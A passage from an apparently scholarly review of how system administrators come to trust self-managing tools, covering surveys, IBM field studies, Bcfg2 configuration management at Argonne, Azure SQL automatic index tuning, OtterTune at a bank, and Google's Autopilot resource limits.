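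| Attribute | Judgement it predicts | Coefficient | Combined effect on attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Information quality | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Verification | Information quality | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Reliability | System quality | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Credibility | System quality | 0.38 | 0.14 |

The last column is calculated by multiplying the published coefficients along each route from an attribute to attitude and adding the results. Accuracy has only one route, through information quality, information satisfaction and usefulness, so its effect is 0.58 × 0.61 × 0.53 × 0.40, or about 0.08. Reliability and credibility have larger effects, although their own coefficients are smaller, because satisfaction with the system makes a tool seem easier to use and also adds to satisfaction with its information.

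These figures are weaker evidence of cause than the word "effect" suggests. The researchers chose the direction of every arrow, and administrators answered all the questions in one sitting, so those who liked a tool may have rated it higher on everything. Credibility is the most doubtful case, because somebody who finds a tool credible is very likely to call it a good system, and the two answers may be nearly the same opinion.

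Situation awareness, which Velasquez and Weisband defined as a tool's ability to provide information about the overall state of the system, did not significantly predict what administrators thought of a tool. Respondents nevertheless said it mattered to them, rating its importance at 3.7 on average, with answers ranging from 1 to 5. This complicates the claim that administrators prefer visibility to autonomy, because much of the support for that claim comes from what administrators say they want.

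The result is weaker evidence against the importance of visibility if the term also covers verification, which was significant. Perhaps administrators care less about seeing everything than about proof that a particular action worked. If so, a self-healing tool that restarts a web server would gain more trust by reporting that the server is answering requests again than by offering a better dashboard. This is a guess, because the survey did not cover such tools.

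It is also possible that some respondents' most-used tool was a text editor, which nobody expects to report on the state of the network. With 125 respondents and many overlapping attributes, the model could also easily have missed a modest effect. Poor questions are a less likely explanation, because the three that the researchers kept on situation awareness got consistent answers.

A bigger difficulty is that everyone rated the tool they used most. Velasquez and colleagues did this because administrators on the same team used different tools, so it would have been hard to find hundreds of people who used any one of them. But it means that the data include only tools that had succeeded with the people rating them. They omit the tool that failed once and was "out", and any console that an administrator gave up because she could not tell what it was doing.

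If administrators drop opaque tools early, the tools they keep will all be fairly transparent, and the remaining differences in transparency will predict very little. An opaque tool that stays in daily use probably has some compensating strength, such as speed, so its user rates it highly anyway. The survey can help designers improve tools that administrators already accept, but it cannot show why administrators reject a tool, which is what vendors of self-managing features most needed to know.

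### Advice from software

In *Deciding When to Trust Automation in a Policy-Based City Management Game* (2007), Kenya Oduor and Christopher Campbell of IBM had students run a large city in a computer game, making decisions about its infrastructure with advice from software assistants. Some students had highly reliable assistants, and others had assistants that sometimes gave poor advice. Couch and Chiarini (2007), in their conference summary *CHIMIT ’07*, report that the players eventually ignored the unreliable assistants and, to a lesser degree, the reliable ones too.

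The players evidently noticed the difference in quality, so their trust was calibrated to some extent. Ignoring the reliable assistants looks like disuse, and the evidence for that is stronger than in the data centres because the researchers set the quality of the advice themselves. But the players were students who lost nothing if an imaginary city failed, and making the decisions is most of the fun of such a game. An administrator at three in the morning might be much more willing to take advice, or much more afraid of taking bad advice.

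Oduor and Campbell concluded that people need software to be reliable and also need some view of how it decides. They suggested that an autonomic system should reveal some of its reasoning or show how accurate its earlier decisions had been. They had not tested this suggestion. In Couch and Chiarini's description of the study, the groups differed in how reliable their assistants were, not in how much the assistants explained.

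Another experiment from the same conference suggests that extra information can reassure people without helping them. Bin Lin, Aaron Brown and Joseph Hellerstein used route planning on a map as a stand-in for configuring computers. According to Couch and Chiarini, people who could see guidance found the task easier, but they took about as long as the others and made somewhat more errors. An explanation from a self-managing tool might likewise raise an administrator's trust without making that trust match the tool's reliability more closely.

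In *Combining Visualization and Statistical Analysis to Improve Operator Confidence and Efficiency*, Bodík, Friedman and colleagues (2005) paired a failure detector with a visual display that let operators examine the evidence themselves. They proposed the display as a way to win operators' confidence in new autonomic tools. The detector searches a website's access logs, which record requests from visitors' browsers, for changes in behaviour that may indicate a failure. If a fault kept customers from reaching the payment page, for example, requests for that page would fall. The detector requires no changes to the site's own software.

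The display shows operators the traffic pattern, which may let them dismiss a false alarm at a glance without understanding the statistics behind it. Bodík and colleagues evaluated their tools on logs from the shopping site Ebates.com and reported that the tools improved failure detection and made it faster. These results give operators good reason to have confidence in the tools, but they don't measure that confidence. The tools also left repairs to people, so the evaluation could not show whether operators who believed an alarm would have let the software act on it.

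### Firewall administrators and the graphical interface

In *System Administrators Prefer Command Line Interfaces, Don't They?*, Voronkov, Martucci and Lindskog (2019) surveyed 300 current and former firewall administrators. Seventy percent mainly used a graphical interface to administer firewalls, and 24 percent a command line. Sixty percent preferred the graphical interface, and 32 percent the command line. These results differed from the standard view in the research by 2018, which was that administrators favour the command line.

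In Takayama and Kandogan's sample, by contrast, 65 percent had mainly used command lines. We can't tell whether tastes changed over the 12 years between the surveys, because the two groups differed in too many other ways. The earlier survey covered system administration in general, while a firewall is largely a list of rules about which traffic may pass, which is easier to take in when a program lays it out on a screen. Nearly three-quarters of the firewall administrators spent four hours a week or less on the task, and people forget commands they seldom use. About 80 percent of the firewall administrators came from a single Reddit forum. The earlier result has a weakness too, because a group made up mostly of command-line users was likely to rate command lines well.

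Of the 209 people who mainly used a graphical interface, 40 (about one in five) would have preferred something else, and 30 of those wanted the command line. This is the gap between attitude and reliance that Lee and See describe. Voronkov and colleagues did not establish why these people used an interface they did not prefer, but the employer may have chosen the firewall, or the command line may have lacked something they needed.

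The share who preferred a graphical interface fell from 70 percent of those with basic knowledge to 54 percent of the experts, although the basic group had only 20 people. Even the experts' figure seems inconsistent with the respondent's view that only unqualified people needed a graphical interface. Not all of the other experts chose the command line, since some wanted to control the firewall through other programs or to combine several methods. Karlstad University's *Towards more usable firewalls*, about Voronkov's later thesis, reports that people's preference between two ways of presenting firewall rules also depended on their expertise.

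Respondents mentioned automation most often as a strength of command-line interfaces (CLIs), 64 times, and mentioned transparency 21 times. One wrote, "With a CLI, you know exactly what the firewall is doing". Comments on graphical interfaces mentioned a better overview or understanding of the configuration 124 times. People on both sides therefore chose their interface partly for what it let them see. The command line shows the exact setting, and the graphical interface shows how the settings fit together, so knowing that an administrator values visibility is not enough to predict which one she will choose.

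An administrator's preference for the command line doesn't show how much she would let a tool do alone. An interface is a way to give orders and read reports, while autonomy concerns whether the tool can act without an order. An administrator who types commands may have written scripts that restart failed servers overnight, while a colleague who likes his graphical console may use it to approve every change by hand. A researcher who treated a preference for the command line as a sign of resistance to automation would misjudge both. The 64 mentions of automation suggest that this mistake would be common.

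Administrators' interface preferences show that they want a tool to report current information they can check, and that they want to build the tool into their own scripts. They would probably distrust the reports of a self-managing tool that used only a slow console, and an administrator who does not believe a tool's report of a fault is unlikely to let the tool repair it.

However, administrators who believe the report may still not let the tool act on its own. Velasquez and colleagues observed that vendors' automated tools gave administrators little comfort, because employers often hold administrators responsible for any failure. Much of Steve's system was already automated, but he and his colleagues were still responsible for all of it. To measure how willing administrators are to let a tool act, a researcher would need a tool with both an advisory and an automatic mode, and would need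 to record which mode they left it in.

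## Home-made automation and configuration agents, 2003 to 2012

In the decade after IBM's announcement, administrators wrote many scripts to automate their chores, which suggests that they did not dislike automation as such. Some also installed configuration agents, programs that compare a machine's settings with a written description and correct any differences. One of these agents, Bcfg2, could either correct the differences or only list them, so the mode a site used shows how far its administrators let the agent act.

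### What administrators automated for themselves

IBM's field team kept visiting sites after its 2004 paper and eventually observed or interviewed more than 30 administrators and other staff in companies, universities and government laboratories. Kandogan, Maglio and colleagues (2009) report in *Scripting Practices in Complex Systems Management* that people wrote their own tools throughout the job, for monitoring, backups, storage design and tracking equipment.

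Many of these tools did jobs that no supplied tool did. In one critical situation ("crit-sit"), the experts wanted to compare the number of connections at two servers. The vendor supplied a display for only one of them, so Rob, a web administrator, wrote a short script for the other to print the time and the number of connections. *A1* (Kandogan, Haber and colleagues, 2005) reports that Rob, and later three others, spent more than an hour getting both values onto one line. Rob's script was not a sign that he distrusted a supplied tool, since that server had none.

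Another administrator spent his own money on a program that searched log files and status pages for signs of failure and paged him when it found any. He told Haber and Bailey that before he set it up, one system had been practically useless for two days before anybody noticed (*Design Guidelines for System Administration Tools Developed through Ethnographic Field Studies*, 2007). That he spent his own money is strong evidence that he wanted automation, at least the kind that reports problems.

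One database administrator rejected his graphical console because it was too slow. He said he could forget about the console when a very large database was about to crash and he had five minutes to find and close the connection responsible. Vendors also annoyed administrators by automating too little. At a conference panel written up in ACM Queue, one administrator described automating an installation on 2,000 desktop PCs except for one window where somebody had to click OK. The first item on the resulting list of requests to vendors was an option to install software silently.

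Administrators seemed to the researchers to keep some manual steps on purpose. For the table move in which a missing semicolon delayed her so long, Christine wrote seven scripts instead of one, with instructions to check the results between them. "It is easier to back out if you catch it early on," she said.

Kandogan and colleagues thought that these checks were meant to make the procedure more reliable, and one episode from the rehearsal supports them. Mike noticed that the database had not returned the error message it normally gave when they changed the main index of a table, so he concluded that they had skipped a step. He wrote another script, Christine ran it, and the message appeared. He called it "a good message". A program that stopped at every error would have halted when this harmless message appeared, but would not have noticed when it was missing.

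However, the researchers also say that error handling was very difficult to script, because some errors were serious, some trivial and some expected. So the administrators may have checked manually because they preferred to, or only because they couldn't program an alternative. To tell which, we would need to see what they did when offered a script that handled errors well.

Haber and Bailey's guidelines leave room for such checks by recommending scripts that run some parts automatically and wait for a person at others. They also recommend undo, which the team had already proposed in 2004, and ways to check a script before running it, see what it would change and roughly how long it would take, and pause a long operation. They want tools to log who started an operation, with an optional comment on why. Several of these recommendations address breakdowns the team had filmed.

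### Letting administrators build tools that act

A1, the system named in the 2005 paper's title, was IBM's attempt to make home-made tools easier to build. It looked like a spreadsheet, but a cell could hold a live connection to a server, and a change in one cell could trigger commands in another. Rob could have put the server connection in one cell and a clock in a second, used a third to collect the number of connections at each tick, and added a line to email him if that number went above 100. A second paper on A1, by Haber, Kandogan and colleagues (2005), describes a central repository where administrators could publish their spreadsheets for others to use.

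The team tested A1 with seven administrators and five programmers in three-hour sessions. After a tutorial and a practice exercise, each person had to build a small self-managing tool that watched the disk where a web server kept its logs. The tool had to email the administrator as the disk filled up, then stop the web server and start a backup when the disk was full. A second, harder version also had to switch the logs to another disk by itself.

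Five people finished both tools, three finished only the first, and four finished part of the first. On average, they wrote 79 percent of the first tool correctly, got 6 percent wrong and left out 15 percent, which is respectable for people who had been introduced to the language an hour earlier. But they automated the backup because the exercise required it, so the study shows that some administrators can build tools that act alone, but not whether they would choose to run them. Kandogan and colleagues were running trials at real sites, and reported a lot of interest but no results yet.

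### Who decides about an intrusion alert

Security teams had many automated tools for monitoring and reporting. Haber and Kandogan's *Security Administration in the Wild* describes two visits the IBM researchers made in 2004 to a group that protected several hundred computers at a large university. Intrusion detection systems searched network traffic for suspicious patterns and emailed alerts to the staff. They reported anything that might matter, so most alerts were false alarms. A junior administrator called Aaron checked his email for new alerts five to ten times an hour.

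Haber's *Sensemaking Sysadmins* follows one alert from start to finish. A previously compromised computer had sent a file to another machine. Aaron searched the web log for the file's name and recognised a package for testing computer performance. He looked up the machine's owner in a database, then searched the web for the owner's name and found references to parallel programming, which made the file seem reasonable. Finally he opened the machine's web page and found that the transfer was legitimate, because the machine belonged to a research group that studied the performance of parallel computers.

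Haber and Kandogan, in *Security Administrators* (2007), point out that sometimes a legitimate action differs from an illegitimate one only in who did it. During a meeting about past attacks, one of the researchers searched the web for a hacking tool that somebody had mentioned. Within minutes, an administrator working elsewhere had traced the search to his laptop, probed the machine and asked in the team's chat room who was using it. A system that blocked suspects automatically might have cut him off, although he was only a curious visitor.

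According to *Collaboration in System Administration*, the administrators made the final decision about whether suspicious activity was an attack. Aaron was willing to risk disconnecting innocent people, so fear of doing so does not fully explain why the administrators made this decision themselves. When he learned that a new virus communicated through port 1034, he wrote a quick filter to search the logs, which could exceed several gigabytes a day, for machines that had used that port. He had those machines taken off the network, which a program could have done by the same rule, and only then looked up their owners and read more about the virus. One machine was clearly infected.

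The team had other reasons to decide for themselves how to respond to attacks. They sometimes let an attack continue so that they could trace it to its source and help the police, and an automatic block would have warned the attacker. Human attackers would also look for another way in, so the right response could change from one week to the next.

The university team used detectors to pick out events that deserved attention, and people decided how to respond. The team was still using its detectors, which fits poorly with Parasuraman and Riley's point that false alarms lead to disuse. Aaron kept reading the alerts although most were false, probably because reading them was his job and a missed attack would do far more harm than the loss of a few minutes. Evidence that security staff refused to let a detector block traffic would have to come from a team that had a working automatic block and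 left it off.

### How a configuration agent works

A configuration agent makes changes as well as reporting them. It works from a declaration of which programs a machine should have, which services it should run and what each settings file should contain. Administrators edit the declaration on a central server, and the agent makes each machine match it.

Desai, Bradshaw and colleagues (2005), in *A Case Study in Configuration Management Tool Deployment*, describe how Bcfg2 works. At each run, the program on the machine downloads its part of the declaration, takes an inventory of the machine and marks every difference. It also checks for extras, such as a package somebody installed by hand. It then makes the corrections and reports to the server whether the machine is "clean" or "dirty", what it changed and what it failed to change. In a dry run, it skips the corrections.

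Bcfg2 can recognise extra items on a machine because its declaration describes the complete machine. *Building Accurate Configuration Management with Bcfg2* (Desai, 2006) contrasts it on this point with CFEngine, an older configuration tool.

An agent like this comes closer to IBM's self-healing than anything in the team's data-centre cases. But it restores what somebody wrote down rather than working out what a system needs, so it will copy any mistake in the declaration to every machine the declaration covers.

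### A repair that disappears overnight

Suppose an online shop runs an agent on its web servers at 2:00 every morning. At 4:10 on Tuesday afternoon, one server starts rejecting customers' connections because its settings file allows only 150 at once. The administrator on call changes the limit to 400 and restarts the web server, and by 4:20 customers can buy things again. She means to update the declaration but gets interrupted.

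At 2:00 the agent compares the file with the declaration, which still has the value 150, then restores the old file and restarts the web server. Few people are shopping at that hour, so nothing goes wrong until 9:15, when the server starts turning customers away again. A colleague who has heard about Tuesday's repair opens the file, finds 150, and may well think she never saved her change.

The agent has worked as designed. It cannot distinguish an urgent repair from a careless edit or an intruder's tampering, because all three are differences from the declared configuration. The seven hours between the reversal and the failure make the cause harder to find. If the agent ran every half hour, it would undo the repair while the administrator was still at her desk, and although this would annoy her more, she could more easily work out what had happened.

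She can make the repair last by changing the declaration, which also gives any replacement server the new setting. But the declaration may cover forty web servers, some without enough memory for 400 connections, so she has to test the change or write an exception for this machine. She may also need a colleague's approval, and all this takes time while customers wait.

An administrator who needs a new setting on one server could exempt the file that contains it, so that the agent doesn't overwrite it. That takes a minute and affects one machine. But the server will no longer receive later changes to the central copy of that file, including security fixes. If the machine fails and somebody rebuilds it from the declaration, the new setting will be gone. This is why Desai and colleagues wanted to eliminate settings that existed on only one machine.

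Stopping the agent is the crudest option. It works even if the administrator doesn't know which file matters, but it also stops every other correction and update. If nobody remembers to restart the agent, the server could be missing six months of security patches before anyone notices.

If the agent had been doing dry runs, the 2:00 run would have produced a message showing that the value was 400 in the file and 150 in the declaration. She could have read it over breakfast and corrected the declaration before the shop got busy. But every change, even an urgent patch, would then have to wait for a person, and somebody would have to read the messages every day.

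The kind of log Haber and Bailey recommended would have shown her colleague what happened, if it also recorded the agent's changes. The log would not have saved the repair, because the agent would have ignored her comment explaining it.

### Bcfg2 at Argonne

Desai and colleagues introduced Bcfg2 in the Mathematics and Computer Science Division of Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research laboratory. The division had nearly 200 researchers, programmers, students and visitors, with several hundred workstations and three large computer clusters. The group that ran these machines had developed the tool in-house, so the case study comes from people who wanted it to succeed. Even so, they write that the outcome was in doubt for much of the time, and that at many points administrators did not trust the tool.

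The case study does not identify or count the administrators who resisted. It has 12 authors, and *System Management Methodologies with Bcfg2* (;login:, 2006) puts the systems group at 12 people, so some of those who resisted probably co-wrote the case study.

Desai and colleagues describe the administrators' concerns and consider them reasonable, since administrators bear the brunt of any failure. Everyone was already overworked, and learning a new tool took time. The group had its own utilities and ways of doing things, and people were attached to what they had built. They were used to making detailed changes themselves and wanted a good deal of evidence that the tool's methods were equivalent to theirs. They also had to trust the tool to carry out changes properly, and this took longer than trusting it to describe the settings they needed.

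None of these objections is to automation itself. Administrators who defend their own utilities are defending automation they wrote, and those who want evidence may be satisfied once they have it.

The group chose Bcfg2 in the summer of 2004 and introduced it along with a new operating system. Administrators tried it first on their own desktops. One ran an old and a new desktop side by side for several weeks to find out what the new one lacked. Volunteers tried it next, and then the group rebuilt nearly 80 desktops in a month. At this stage every machine ran Bcfg2 each night, and Bcfg2 made whatever changes the declaration required.

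When the group turned to its existing servers, it decided that some machines were too important for automatic changes. It had Bcfg2 do a nightly dry run on the servers and send the results to the administrator responsible. On the clusters, Bcfg2 ran between jobs so that it would not disturb calculations.

Argonne started Bcfg2 in automatic mode and moved to advisory mode where a mistake would do more harm. Barrett and colleagues had suggested the opposite order, with recommendations first and automation later. The group's confidence in the tool's correctness had greatly increased as it fixed bugs, and it attributes the move to the importance of the servers, not to a bad change by Bcfg2. Its trust in the tool therefore varied between machines, which is the kind of variation Lee and See thought well-calibrated trust should show.

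From then on, nearly all development went into reports. Administrators could see, by email or on a web page, the state of every machine, its pending changes and when it had last contacted the server. They could spot a machine that had stopped receiving updates, as the shop's server would if somebody stopped its agent and forgot to restart it. The reports also let them follow the tool's logic. Desai and colleagues say that this did more for administrators' trust in Bcfg2 than everything else combined.

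That is the authors' impression, and they had no measure of trust to check it against. The reports came after months of experience and bug fixing, which could have raised trust on their own. Still, it is plausible that a nightly list of intended changes gives people the record of correct decisions they need.

*First thoughts on bcfg2*, a practitioner's blog post, offers a little support from outside Argonne. The blogger reports that colleagues often complained that they didn't know what CFEngine was going to do, and were wary of putting it on new machines. The blogger liked Bcfg2's interactive mode because it would let an administrator refine a machine's configuration step by step. This is one person's account, but the complaint matches the last of Wiener's questions about automation, what it will do next.

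At Argonne, administrators eventually allowed Bcfg2 to rebuild and manage the most important machines. They may not have let it act on its own, since "manage" could still mean a nightly dry run followed by a person's approval. Desai and colleagues do not say that any server went back to automatic changes. The case shows that visibility helped a self-managing tool spread to more machines, but not whether it led anyone to give the tool more freedom on a machine where they had first withheld it.

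The authors estimate that maintaining the workstations and servers had taken three people working full time, and afterwards took between a third and a half of one person's time. Some of the saving may have come from replacing an old operating system at the same time. The authors also acknowledge that the group was easy to win over, because it already believed in configuration management, got on well together and included somebody who worked on both the tool and the division's machines.

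### Haber's view in 2010

In his USENIX talk looking back on the field studies, Haber asked whether other industries had achieved what IBM wanted. Passenger jets used to carry a flight engineer, a third person in the cockpit who kept the aircraft's systems working, until designers automated most of that job and left the rest to the two pilots. But aircraft of one model are nearly identical, change slowly and carry well-defined loads, while company computer systems vary far more and change much faster. Haber thought automation had allowed these systems to become so complicated, and had only just kept up with that complexity.

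Haber thought the instructions were the biggest obstacle to fully autonomic systems. Administrators turn business goals into working systems, and nobody writes those goals in a form a machine can use. Even a careful policy contains terms that people have to interpret and sometimes negotiate. Haber believed that fully autonomic systems were possible, but that they would need software that truly understood human language, and he did not expect such software soon.

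This makes his rule that a black box must be completely reliable or partly transparent more demanding than it first appears. The shop's agent was completely reliable in that it followed the declaration exactly, but it still brought back the fault because the declaration had been out of date since 4:20 on Tuesday afternoon. The administrator could have safely ignored the details only if the declaration had also been correct.

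## Self-tuning databases and automatic resource allocation, 2003 to 2026

A self-tuning tool measures the load on a system, works out a setting, and changes it when the load changes, whereas the shop's agent enforced a value that somebody had written down. Cloud companies have run self-tuning tools on very large numbers of systems and can count how many customers have one switched on, but the count includes customers who never made a choice.

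### How an index tuner works

An index in a database works much like the index at the back of a book. With an index on email addresses, a shop's database can find one customer without reading the whole customer table. But each index takes up space, and the database has to update it whenever somebody adds a row, so an unnecessary index slows the system down. Administrators have to decide which indexes are worth having, and the answer changes as applications change.

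Azure SQL Database, Microsoft's cloud database service, includes a tuner that can make these decisions. Microsoft's *Automatic tuning overview* explains the steps. Suppose the shop adds a page where staff look up orders by postcode, and every lookup reads the whole orders table. The tuner monitors queries continuously, so it can identify an index on the postcode as a likely improvement. It then estimates how much space the index would need, and rejects the index if it would leave the database more than 90 percent full. It makes no recommendations for tables larger than 10 GB.

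If the tuner has permission to act, it waits until the processor and disks are quiet, builds the index, and measures whether the queries run faster. The measurement takes between 30 minutes and 72 hours, depending on how often the queries run. The tuner keeps the index only if the queries are faster, and removes it immediately if performance gets worse. Barrett and colleagues had wanted administrators to have an undo command, and this tuner undoes its own changes automatically.

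A test of up to three days can still miss harm. Suppose the shop imports a month of orders from its branches on the last night of each month. The new index slows the import because the database has to update the index for every order. If the tuner built the index on the 5th, the test ended by the 8th and found nothing wrong. Microsoft keeps the history of automatic changes for only 21 days unless the customer arranges to store it elsewhere. An administrator who investigates the slow import on the 1st may find an index she did not create and no entry to explain it.

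Lee and See wrote that people base their trust in automation on how well it performs, how it works and what its designers intended it for. To judge the index tuner on those grounds, an administrator would need to see the measured effect of its earlier changes, the queries that led to the latest one, and the goal it was optimizing for. She would also need to know which regular jobs had not run during the test, because otherwise a long list of successes could lead her to trust the tuner too much.

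### Advisory mode, automatic mode and the default

An administrator can leave the tuner in advisory mode and apply its recommendations one at a time. If she presses the "Apply" button in Microsoft's web portal, the tuner tests the recommended index and removes it if it does not help, as in automatic mode. The tuner does not test or remove the index if she copies the commands and runs them herself.

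*Automatic Index Management in Azure SQL Database* (2018), an article for database professionals, pointed out that people who run the tuner's recommended commands themselves also have to test the changes themselves. Those who distrust the tuner may well prefer this option, since they can read the commands first and choose their own maintenance window. It looks like the most cautious choice, but it removes the safeguard of automatic testing. The author accepted that some readers were not ready to "hand over the reins" and advised them at least to check the recommendations.

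Administrators can also refuse one change and leave automatic mode on. Microsoft's *Find and apply performance recommendations* explains that the tuner won't automatically apply a recommendation that someone has discarded unless that person restores it to the list. Counting only the databases with the tuner switched on would miss this narrow kind of override.

Das, Grbic and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Indexing Millions of Databases in Microsoft Azure SQL Database*, wrote that the indexing service generated recommendations for every database and implemented them automatically for "a large fraction". They also reported that it had significantly improved the performance of hundreds of thousands of databases. This is Microsoft's own account of its product, though it draws on experience with live systems at a scale no outside researcher could match. It shows that automatic indexing was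 widely used, but not that every database's administrator had chosen it.

Customers originally had to turn automatic mode on. Microsoft said in an early announcement that they could "opt-in" to a "complete hands-off tuning experience". It later announced in *Automatic tuning will be a new default* that from 15 January 2018 it would gradually switch automatic tuning on for every server whose owner had not configured it. Owners would get an email two weeks beforehand and could opt out.

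A default setting can greatly change how many administrators use a tuner without changing what any of them think of it. Suppose that, of 100 administrators, 20 want the tuner on, 10 want it off, and 70 never look at the setting. Then 20 percent use the tuner if it is off by default, and 90 percent use it if it is on by default. The 70 may have no opinion of the tuner, or may not know that it exists.

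Microsoft's current documentation gives different defaults for different products. In Azure SQL Database, the tuner does not create or drop indexes unless an administrator turns those options on. By default, it does correct execution plans, the sequences of steps the database follows to answer queries, by returning to the last good plan when a new one is slower. In SQL database in Fabric, index creation is on by default. Two administrators with the same opinion of automatic indexing could therefore be counted as a user and a non-user because their employers bought different products. The 2018 announcement did not list the options the new default would turn on, so it is unclear whether they included index creation.

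Settings that administrators chose themselves would be better evidence than the total, and Microsoft's system distinguishes them from settings that a database inherited. The number of owners who turned the tuner on when they had to opt in, and the number who turned it off after the email, would be some evidence of trust and distrust. Even an "off" setting needs checking, because the system can temporarily disable the tuner to protect performance, in which case it displays the message "Disabled by the system".

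### Machine-learned tuning at a bank

Other tuners adjust a database's settings, such as how much memory it uses for recently read data. In *An Inquiry into Machine Learning-based Automatic Configuration Tuning Services*, Van Aken, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested one such tuner, OtterTune, at the multinational bank Société Générale. OtterTune came out of research at Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers who tested it came from that university, Princeton, the bank, and the company that was selling OtterTune.

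They used an application that tracks IT requests from the bank's roughly 140,000 employees. They made five copies of its database, each about 1.1 terabytes, on virtual machines with the same hardware configuration as the live system, which the tuner never changed. They also recorded two hours of real queries.

In each round, the software restarted a copy of the database with new settings, restored the data, replayed ten minutes of queries and measured the total time it spent on requests. The bank's administrators preferred this measure because it let them compare the effects of different parts of the database. A learning algorithm then used the results so far to propose the next settings. Each session of 150 rounds took three to five days.

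The best settings improved on the bank's own by 45 percent. The bank's settings were a reasonable baseline, because its administrators had tuned a general configuration for this type of work and adjusted it further for this application. But the general configuration changed only four to six of more than 400 settings.

Three changes in the best configurations made the most difference: raising the main memory cache from 4 GB to between 20 and 30 GB, enlarging a second cache for large objects, and switching to newer query-planning features. An administrator could have understood and checked each change, so a tuner that only made recommendations might have delivered much of the improvement.

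An administrator still had to choose the settings to tune and rank them by their expected effect. When the researchers let OtterTune pick ten settings instead, the two best methods achieved improvements of about 40 percent, but three others managed only 17 to 26 percent. One of the two best was a form of random sampling that involved no learning. With 20 settings, one learning algorithm failed to beat the bank's configuration in any of its three sessions.

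Van Aken and colleagues blame the poor result partly on unstable storage. Their claim that this experiment removed the human entirely is too strong, because OtterTune learned its ranking from the earlier sessions, in which an administrator had chosen the settings.

Some proposed configurations stopped the database from starting because they required more memory than the machine had. Others let it start but crashed it later, because Oracle allocates memory for its main cache gradually and does not check the total at startup. The researchers also cancelled any replay that lasted more than 45 minutes, which affected 2 to 27 percent of replays, depending on the learning algorithm. A bad configuration wastes an hour at most on a copy, but on the live system it might have stopped thousands of people from working, so refusing to let the tuner experiment there would not be disuse.

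Changes are also hard to test on a live system because its performance can vary even when the settings stay the same. The researchers ran the same queries with the same settings once a week for six months and found that one machine's performance could vary fourfold. They suspected the shared storage. A tuner that compared one day with the next might keep a harmful change because the storage was faster on the second day, or undo a good one because the storage was slower. To account for this, the researchers ran each final configuration nine times across three machines, which a live database could not easily do.

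Privacy and the need for approval could limit use of the tuner, however well it worked. The bank could not use algorithms that read its queries, because the queries contained data that could identify people. Van Aken and colleagues also count getting approval from everyone concerned as part of the work of tuning, so an administrator might be convinced by the results and still decide that tuning one application was not worth the effort.

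### What a tuning company's customers wanted to control

OtterTune's co-founder Bohan Zhang later gave a vendor's account of selling the tuner to customers. He had also worked on the bank study, so the two accounts are not independent. According to Zhang, in *Lessons Learned from Automatically Optimizing Databases Using Machine Learning*, the bank's method was impractical for real customers. Usually because of the cost, they did not keep even one suitable test copy, though Barrett and colleagues had wanted administrators to have several. They also could not record and replay their queries.

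OtterTune therefore tuned live databases. Zhang says that most customers allowed this but needed "control over what, when, and why changes are applied". The company let them set the hours in which it could make changes, put upper and lower bounds on each setting, schedule restarts, and require a person's approval. It also gave reasons for its recommendations, which Zhang thought helped build trust.

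These customers agreed, with conditions, to let OtterTune work on live systems, a permission that the surveys about consoles did not cover. People who sign up for a tuning service are probably more willing than others to let software tune their databases. Zhang does not quantify "most" or say how many customers required approval for every change. Those who did were using OtterTune in advisory mode, even if they had agreed to let it work on a live system.

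The company's main difficulty was that database tuning was a low priority. Zhang called it "more of a vitamin than a painkiller". Many users tried the product free for a month, got most of the benefit, and left. Good settings keep working after the tuner is removed. A usage record would show that these users had switched the tuner off, but Zhang does not suggest that it had surprised or harmed them. Anyone using switch-offs as evidence of distrust has to exclude such cases.

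Zhang also wondered whether a firm with five engineers for 1,000 databases would hire more if it had 2,000 databases. He was explaining why customers would not pay much, but the example also suggests why they might rely on a tuner they doubted. With 400 databases each, engineers could hardly study every recommendation, so they would have to let the tool act or leave most of the databases untuned.

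### How Autopilot sets a limit

Google's internal cloud runs each program, or "job", as a number of copies called tasks, each with a limit on how much memory and processor time it may use. The system may stop a task that exceeds its memory limit, to protect the others on the same machine, while a task that exceeds its processor limit may only slow down. Engineers who set the limits by hand therefore ask for more than the job needs, and the surplus is wasted. *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) describes how Google automated the setting of these limits.

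The simpler version of Autopilot relies on statistics of past use. Suppose an engineer would have reserved 10 GB of memory for a new job with one task. Autopilot has recorded the task's peak memory use in each of 100 five-minute windows. The peak was 2 GB in 99 windows and 6 GB in the other.

A limit of 2 GB would have been enough in 99 percent of the windows. But Autopilot weights each window by the memory used, so busy periods count for more. The 99 quiet windows have a combined weight of 99 × 2 = 198, and the busy one adds 6, for a total of 204. A limit of 2 GB therefore covers 198/204, or about 97 percent, of the total weight. For a job that can tolerate few crashes, Autopilot has to cover 98 percent, so it chooses 6 GB. It then adds a safety margin of 10 to 15 percent, which at 10 percent brings the limit to 6.6 GB.

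The engineer can tell Autopilot that the job tolerates crashes better. At the intermediate tolerance level, Autopilot bases the memory limit on half the peak or the amount that covers 60 percent of the weighted use, whichever is larger. Here those amounts are 3 GB and 2 GB, so the limit is 3.3 GB with the margin included. This saves memory, but another spike to 6 GB could crash the task.

If the job stays at 2 GB, the spike's share of the weighted total falls below 2 percent after roughly four more hours. Autopilot applies the highest recommendation from the past hour, so the original 6.6 GB limit drops to 2.2 GB about an hour later. It is designed to raise limits quickly and lower them slowly. It also halves the weight of a memory reading every 48 hours and of a processor reading every 12, but the example leaves this out because it makes little difference over a few hours.

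The limit on processor time depends on the kind of work. A batch job, such as an overnight calculation, gets its average use plus the margin. If it needs one core half the time and three cores the other half, its average is two cores and its limit is about 2.2. The job may run slowly at its busiest, but it can catch up later. A service with users waiting for answers gets enough to cover 90 or 95 percent of its weighted use.

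A more advanced version uses machine learning. It contains many simple models, which differ in how quickly they discount old readings and how much margin they add. Autopilot scores each model on the job's past use and chooses the one with the best score. A model loses points if its limit would have been too low or wastefully high, or would have changed too often. Rzadca and colleagues wanted the models to be simple partly because the limits had to be "explainable to the job owner".

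### How Autopilot spread through Google

Autopilot's developers first had to convince themselves that each new method worked. They tested it on saved records of past jobs, then in dry runs on the live system, and found bugs by examining the jobs for which it did worst. Next they let it set real limits for a small fraction of users in one cluster, a group of about 10,000 machines. Other clusters could take over the work if it failed completely. After this trial, they extended it to the rest of the company one cluster at a time, with hours in between.

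To win over job owners, Google showed Autopilot's proposed limits on the standard monitoring dashboard, even for jobs that did not use Autopilot. Owners could see what it would have done on a busy Monday or after a new release, and compare that with what the job had needed. The dashboard served much the same purpose as Argonne's reports on Bcfg2, and as in that case, growing experience may account for some of the trust.

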